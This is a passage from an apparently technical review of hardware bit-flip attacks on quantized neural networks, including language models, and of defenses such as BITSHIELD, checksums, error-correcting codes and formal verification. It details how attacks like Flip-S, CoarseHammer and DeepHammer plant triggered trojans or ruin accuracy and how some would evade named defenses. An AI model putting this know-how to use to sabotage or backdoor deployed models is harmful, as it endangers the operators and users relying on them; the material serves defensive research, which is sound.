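The simpler kind is a canary, a checksum comparison that runs before each layer and crashes the program if the code has changed. Because a flip can disable a canary too, there is also a guard that monitors the model's decisions. The guard measures how far the model's output is from equal probabilities for all classes, and backpropagates that distance through the last layer. It adds up the sizes of the resulting gradients to get one number for each input. Before deployment, the defender records the range of this number on the training data and widens it:

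lower limit = minimum − 0.3 × (average − minimum)

upper limit = maximum + 0.3 × (maximum − average)

If the training data give a minimum of 2, an average of 6 and a maximum of 12, the limits are 0.8 and 13.8, and any number outside them triggers an alarm.

The masking that ties the guard to the code's checksum uses XOR. For example, if the guard needs the number 0110 and the correct checksum is 1010, the compiler stores their XOR, 1100. The running program then XORs 1100 with a fresh checksum. If the code is intact, the checksum is 1010 and the guard gets 0110. If a flip changes the checksum to 0011, the guard gets 1111 instead, and its result will probably fall outside the limits. Skipping the XOR doesn't help the attacker, because the guard then works with the masked number.

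Chen and colleagues tested BITSHIELD in simulation against attackers who knew its design. An attack counted as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without an alarm or a crash. On unprotected programs, 98.75% of attacks succeeded. With BITSHIELD, none of the 5,000 attempts on the code succeeded, but 7.48% of the 2,500 attempts on the weights did.

BITSHIELD's protection rate of 97.51% is the share of all 7,500 attack attempts that failed. In about a third of the attempts, the attacker found no usable flip and never launched the attack. Of the 5,066 attacks that went ahead, the guard and the canaries caught 4,736, or 93%. BITSHIELD added 2.47% to inference time on average, and 8.22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has a larger last layer. At the chosen limits, it raised no false alarms on ordinary test images.

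BITSHIELD protects weights less well than code because its checksum doesn't cover the weights, so the guard has to detect flipped weights by their effect on the output. When the attacker avoided up to 90% of the weight bits that most affect the guard, the attack success rate rose to 15.29%. Chen and colleagues tested only weight attacks meant to ruin accuracy, so it's unknown whether the guard would detect a trojan like TBT. Combining BITSHIELD with a hash of all the weights would cover both, though reading 94 MB before every inference takes far longer than reading 43 KB.

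### Scale factors

Changing a layer's scale factor changes all the weights that share it, while the stored integers stay the same. If the scale is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039, flipping the lowest exponent bit of its 32-bit floating-point format halves every weight in the layer. Flipping a higher exponent bit can multiply them by 256.

*Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Flip-S, a targeted attack on vision transformers that flips bits in scale factors to add a trojan that responds to a trigger. With 50 flips, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on all five architectures tested, at two levels of quantization, while earlier attacks usually stayed below 80%. Wang and colleagues report that it needs 8 to 20 times fewer flips than the best earlier attack to succeed at least as often.

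Most of the weight checks would miss a changed scale factor. RADAR, HASHTAG and LIMA calculate their signatures from the integer weights, which the attack doesn't change, and NeuroPots checks only its decoys. ModelShield hashes the weights of every layer, so it would detect the change only if the defender included the scale factors in the hashed data. ECC and the MACs in accelerator memory cover scale factors because they protect whatever data the memory holds. Adding the scale factors to a software hash should take almost no time, since a 50-layer network with one 4-byte scale per layer has only 200 bytes of them.

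### Attacks that don't need the weights

Quantized image classifiers, like quantized language models, keep a few numbers in a more precise format than their weights, storing their biases as 32-bit integers. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoarseHammer, an attack on these biases. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the victim's machine and knows the model's architecture, but not its weights, gradients or data.

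A bias is a number added to every output of a channel. Flipping bit k of a stored bias changes it by 2ᵏ times its scale. With a scale of 0.0001, flipping bit 20 changes the bias by about 105, which pushes the whole channel to its upper or lower limit on every input. In ResNet18, the median accuracy loss from one random flip was 75 percentage points in the higher-precision numbers and zero in the 8-bit weights. Random flips across the whole model rarely hit a bias, because the 8-bit weights make up at least 90% of the stored bits.

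Most flips in these numbers do harm, so the attacker doesn't need to hit one exact bit. Suppose one memory cell in 100 million is weak, and the attacker has searched one gigabyte, or 262,144 pages, for weak cells. The chance that some page has a weak cell at one exact position is about 262,144 / 100,000,000, or 0.26%. If any of 1,000 bits on the target page would work, the attacker can expect 2.6 usable pages, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−2.6), or about 93%. In simulated memory with weak cells this rare, CoarseHammer reduced models to guessing in up to 84% of runs, while progressive bit search, DeepHammer and a third attack never did.

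Abumandour and colleagues also attacked models running in PyTorch on a desktop PC with DDR4 memory and Target Row Refresh. All four language models fell to 25% on MMLU, the score for guessing, in the median attack. Most of the image classifiers also fell to about the level of guessing, though ResNet50's accuracy fell only to 21.6%, from 96.1%. (This is evidence about main memory only, since none of the models ran on a GPU.)

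In tests, limiting activations to their normal range made no difference, because 8-bit inference already clips them at almost the same values. DeepDyve's checker model flagged more than 96% of inputs after 20 flips in each of the two models. An operator would therefore notice the attack, but rerunning the main model still gave wrong answers.

They argue from the design of other defenses that the attack would get past them. RADAR, HASHTAG, NeuroPots and the in-place error-correcting code of Guan and colleagues protect only the main weights, and binarized networks leave the biases in a precise format. BITSHIELD covers only compiled programs, not models in PyTorch or llama.cpp. They also expect the attack to get past HammerDodger and ObfusBFA, which move the weights, because it can use any flip in the target numbers. This is less certain, because HammerDodger's monitor compares the model's answers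 with recorded ones and would probably notice such a collapse, and ObfusBFA adds dummy layers, which could change where the biases end up in memory.

A defender can protect these numbers with little overhead because they take up less than 0.04% of the bits in the language models tested, or about 1.3 MB for a model with 3.2 billion 8-bit weights. Checking that much data at 150 GB per second, the speed of RADAR's check on an H200, would take about ten microseconds. ECC would also repair isolated flips in them.

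An attacker who knows a quantized model's architecture and shares its memory can now ruin it without seeing its weights, even if the weights keep changing. Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned six classifiers for 50 epochs while flipping up to four bits per epoch. Four of the classifiers fell to chance accuracy in every run, and the other two dropped from about 95% accuracy to 16% and 25% on average.

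Keeping the weights secret should still hinder targeted attacks such as TBT and TA-LBF, which calculate new values for particular weights. It helps less if the private model is built from a public one. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) considers an attacker who chooses a bit in a language model, then flips the same bit in an image-and-text model built on it, without seeing the second model's weights. The flip can do different damage in the two models because their scale factors differ. Keeping the architecture secret would hinder CoarseHammer and the attack on compiled code, but Abumandour and colleagues cite several studies that recovered architectures from side channels or compiled programs.

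## How should a claim that a model resists bit flips be tested?

Papers on defenses often report how many flips an attacker needs with and without the defense. That number depends on which attack the researchers ran, when they stopped it, and whether a real memory chip could produce the flips. In a convincing test, the attacker knows how the defense works. The test covers untargeted and targeted attacks, several ways of choosing bits, and enough runs to show how much the results vary. Researchers should also report clean accuracy, memory use, inference time and training compute for the same protected model.

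### A fictional defense paper

Suppose a team defends an 8-bit ResNet-18 by storing three copies of the weights of the four layers that progressive bit search attacks most often. Before each inference, the software takes a majority vote on every bit. In the team's tests, the search needs 13 flips to reduce the unprotected model to chance accuracy on ImageNet and 260 for the protected one. Clean accuracy is unchanged, inference takes 2% longer, and the team calls the model 20 times as robust.

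The team's search used most of its 260 flips on bits that the vote restored. An attacker who knows about the vote can flip the same bit in two of the three copies, so the attack takes only 26 flips even if all 13 original bits are in protected layers. Avoiding those layers may take even fewer. When Hosseini and colleagues tested a similar partial defense, an attacker who avoided the protected layers needed hardly any extra flips.

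| Part of the test | What the team did | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Ran the standard search | Attacks that flip two copies or avoid the protected layers |
| Goal | Ruined overall accuracy | Attacks on one image, on one class, and with a trigger |
| Choice of bits | Used gradients | Choice by weight size, and flips in biases, scale factors and the voting code |
| Repetition | Ran the search once | Many runs with different images, with the median and range |
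| Stopping point | Stopped at 0.1% accuracy | Accuracy after every flip |
| Physical limits | Allowed any bit to flip | Flips restricted to the weak cells of several chips |
| Cost | Gave accuracy and inference time | Extra memory, and any retraining |

The missing memory figure could matter a lot. If the four layers hold a fifth of the weights, two extra copies of them would increase the model's size by 40%.

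A few failed attacks are also weak evidence of safety. If an attack fails in all of n independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the 95% confidence level, which is 45% after five runs, 14% after 20 and 3% after 100.

SANAI, the scheme that hides check bits in the weights, has better evidence behind it. Rahaman and colleagues ran 20 trials with 1 to 100 flips on a small language model, and SANAI repaired every attack. They explain that each protected block can contain at most 12 flipped sign bits, which the code can repair, so even an attacker who knows the layout can't overload it with sign flips alone. They also say that flipping a second bit position in some of the weights would defeat the code. When they enlarged the groups to 16, sign flips alone could overload it. The guarantee holds only for the weights the code covers. When they chose those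 weights by size, they missed the small matrices that the attacks target, and the model collapsed as if it had no defense.

### Why the number of flips misleads

Different attacks need very different numbers of flips. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* lists earlier attacks on weights that needed 12 to 24 flips on average, while its own attack on program code needed an average of 1.4. A defense that doubles the number of flips needed to attack the weights may not make the attack on code any harder.

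The number of flips an attack needs also depends on how low accuracy must fall for it to count as a success. Yao and colleagues found that 21 flips cut a ResNet-20 to 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. A version with twice the width still had 14.2% after 30 flips. If accuracy must fall to about the level of guessing, the wider model survived 30 flips, even though it was too inaccurate to be useful. A graph of accuracy after each flip would show how quickly the model became useless.

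The result also depends on which runs researchers count. Yao and colleagues reported the smallest number of flips they found for each network. For VGG-16, their search produced lists of 13, 18 and 20 flips. Dividing a defended model's average by an undefended model's minimum would therefore exaggerate the defense's benefit. Velčický and colleagues analyzed only the TA-LBF attacks that succeeded, and for one network only one of 200 attempts did. An average based on one attack is unreliable, and it leaves out the 199 failures, which count in the defender's favor. Reporting the success rate at several flip budgets would avoid both problems.

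### Flips that a memory chip can produce

Researchers usually flip bits in a software copy of the weights. This is quick, and it can be a harsher test than Rowhammer because any bit can flip. But it can also lead researchers to defend against attacks that are barely feasible with Rowhammer. For example, TBT flipped 84 bits in the last layer of a ten-class ResNet-18, whose 5,120 8-bit weights fill little more than one memory page. Rowhammer can hardly flip that many chosen bits in so little memory, so a defense that raises the number needed from 84 to 300 may add no practical protection against it. The defense could still matter against an attacker who can aim faults at individual cells.

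Triggered attacks are still possible within Rowhammer's limits. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, spread the changes over all the layers and allowed only one flip per memory page. Ten real flips made a ResNet-20 classify at least 92% of images with the trigger as the attacker's chosen class, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 90%.

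DeepHammer faced other physical constraints besides the position and flip direction of the weak cells. Yao and colleagues changed at most one bit in each page of the model and used each location in memory only once. Unplanned flips reduced the damage, so the attack had to avoid them. Restarting the computer could also reverse the direction in which cells appeared to flip, so the attacker had to check them again.

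DeepHammer's search stopped once a model was reduced to guessing, and the most flips any of the 12 networks needed was 24, for ResNet-18. Papers sometimes mistake that number for a hardware limit. Hammering took 66 seconds for 13 flips on VGG-16 and 96 seconds for 20, or about five seconds per flip. At that speed, the fictional team's 260 flips would take 22 minutes if the memory had enough suitable cells.

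The number of suitable cells depends on the chip. Yao and colleagues found about 600,000 weak cells in a 4 GB memory module. A page has 32,768 bit positions, and a cell is useful only if it flips in the right direction, which is true of about half. For one chosen bit of the model, the expected number of suitable pages in the module is therefore

600,000 / 32,768 / 2 ≈ 9.2

If weak cells are scattered at random, the chance that at least one page is suitable is 1 − e^(−9.2), or more than 99.9%. The table repeats the calculation for smaller numbers of weak cells. The last column shows DeepHammer's results when Yao and colleagues reran it on four CIFAR-10 models with a random sample of the weak cells.

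| Weak cells in 4 GB | Expected suitable pages per bit | Critical bits within reach, out of 1,000 | Models reduced to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 9.2 | About 1,000 | 4 of 4 |
| 60,000 | 0.92 | 600 | 4 of 4 |
| 6,000 | 0.092 | 87 | 3 of 4 |
| 600 | 0.0092 | 9 | 2 of 4 |

These figures assume that the attacker can use the whole module. With a tenth of the memory, the attacker's reach drops by one row.

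With 60,000 weak cells, the chance that the module can flip all 13 bits on a fixed list is 0.6¹³, or about 1 in 770. DeepHammer still worked because it searched only among bits that the module could flip, and other bits did nearly as much damage. A test that finds the best 13 bits in software and then checks whether a chip can flip them would therefore make the model look much safer than it is. Model size also matters. ResNet-20, the smallest of the four networks, was the first to resist, probably because it has so few alternative bits to attack.

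Tol and colleagues also estimated the chance of finding a page with weak cells at several chosen positions. In a 128 MB buffer, a match was almost certain for one position, but the chance was about 3% for two and 0.003% for three. They assumed 34 weak cells per page, apparently based on a single page. Their whole buffer averaged only about 12 per page (381,962 weak cells in 32,768 pages), which lowers the chance for two positions to about 0.4%.

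This supports the limit of one flip per page for that chip, but perhaps not for others. Tol and colleagues list averages from 1 to 109 flips per page for 20 DDR3 and DDR4 chips. At 109, the same formula gives about a 30% chance of matching two positions, even in 128 MB. Results from one chip therefore don't carry over to another, so papers should report the assumed flip density.

### Proving that no flip works

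However many attacks fail, an untried one might succeed. Formal verification tries to rule out every attack of a defined kind by mathematical proof. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, describe a tool called BFAVerifier that tries to prove the following property:

For every input x in a chosen region and every change of up to n bits in any one parameter, the network still assigns x to class g.

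The region might contain one image, or every image whose pixels differ from it by at most a small amount. An 8-bit parameter can change in 8 ways with one flip and in 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 162 ways with up to four. A network with 130,000 parameters therefore has about 21 million possible attacks of up to four flips, even if the attacker can change only one parameter.

BFAVerifier checks many bit flips at once by replacing a parameter with a range that contains every value the flips could produce. In an example from the paper, a 4-bit weight is −1, stored as 1111, and the scale is 1/7. The weight multiplies an activation of 1, so its class scores −0.14, below the correct class's score of 0. One flip can change the weight to −5, −3, −2 or 7. For any weight from −5 to −2, the score is between −0.71 and −0.29, so one calculation shows that three of the flips are harmless. The fourth raises the score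 to 1, so the network gives the wrong answer.

For a region of inputs, the activations are ranges too, and the tool carries all the ranges through the network. The results are conservative because a range also includes values that no flip can produce, such as −4 here. If the tool can't prove that a parameter is safe, it halves the range and tries again. It passes the remaining parameters to an exact solver, which looks for an input and a flip that together change the answer. Any such pair is a working attack, and if the solver finds none, the proof is complete.

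Zhang and colleagues checked every parameter in handwritten-digit classifiers with up to five hidden layers of 100 neurons, or about 130,000 parameters. For the largest network, the tool proved the property in 296 of 360 tasks, found an attack in 10, and reached the one-hour time limit in 54. They also tested networks with up to 6 million parameters, but checked only a random sample of the parameters, so they couldn't rule out a fatal flip in the rest.

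The tool also checked small networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. On average, at least 98% of their parameters were safe, but an attacker needs only one unsafe parameter, and the tool found a working attack in 133 of 165 tasks. A defender can use the list of suspect parameters to decide what to protect, though an attacker could use it too.

Even the largest fully checked network is only about a ninetieth the size of ResNet-18. The proof also covers changes to only one parameter, whereas progressive bit search changes many. Allowing two would mean checking 8.4 billion pairs in the largest network, and Zhang and colleagues leave this to future work. They also store biases as small integers, so their results don't cover the 32-bit biases that CoarseHammer attacks. Convolutional layers are harder to verify because they use each stored parameter in many places, and *Security Properties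 of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a flip makes the parameter wrong in all of them. The tool can handle such layers in principle, but its bounds would be less precise.

### Comparing defenses in one setup

Flip counts from different papers are hard to compare, so tests that run several defenses against the same attacks are especially useful. Wang and colleagues ran such a test for Aegis, with up to 500 flips. TBT and TA-LBF succeeded against Aegis less than 13% of the time, far less often than ProFlip did. Against fixed early exits, ProFlip succeeded almost 100% of the time with 200 to 300 flips. None of the attacks was adaptive.

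Tol and colleagues tested four older defenses against their physical attack. They found weight reconstruction and piece-wise clustering ineffective, weight encoding too slow, and binarization-aware training too damaging to accuracy. Clustering had roughly doubled the number of flips that progressive bit search needed, so its value seems to depend heavily on the attack. Liu and Chen ran a similar comparison of defenses on language models.

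Independent replications are valuable because researchers who test their own defense may not look hard for its weaknesses. In *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the Aegis work as a course project at the University of Toronto. They used ProFlip with 50 flips and trained the extra exits on handwritten digits in three ways. The table gives ProFlip's success rates.

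| Network and original training data | Exits trained with simulated flips, as in Aegis | Exits trained normally | Exits trained on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, digits | 22.4% | 34.9% | 11.5% |
| VGG-16, digits | 14.5% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 13.4% | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 14.4% | 15.2% | 10.6% |

Training on rotated, blurred and partly erased images beat training on simulated flips in all four cases. The differences are small except in the first row, and Saragih and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between repeated runs. Inputs also left mostly through the early exits, probably because digits are easy enough that an early classifier is already confident. That would make it easier for an attacker to concentrate flips on a few exits, but the researchers didn't test an adaptive attack. They also didn't run ProFlip on networks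 without the extra exits, so the results don't show how much the exits themselves help.
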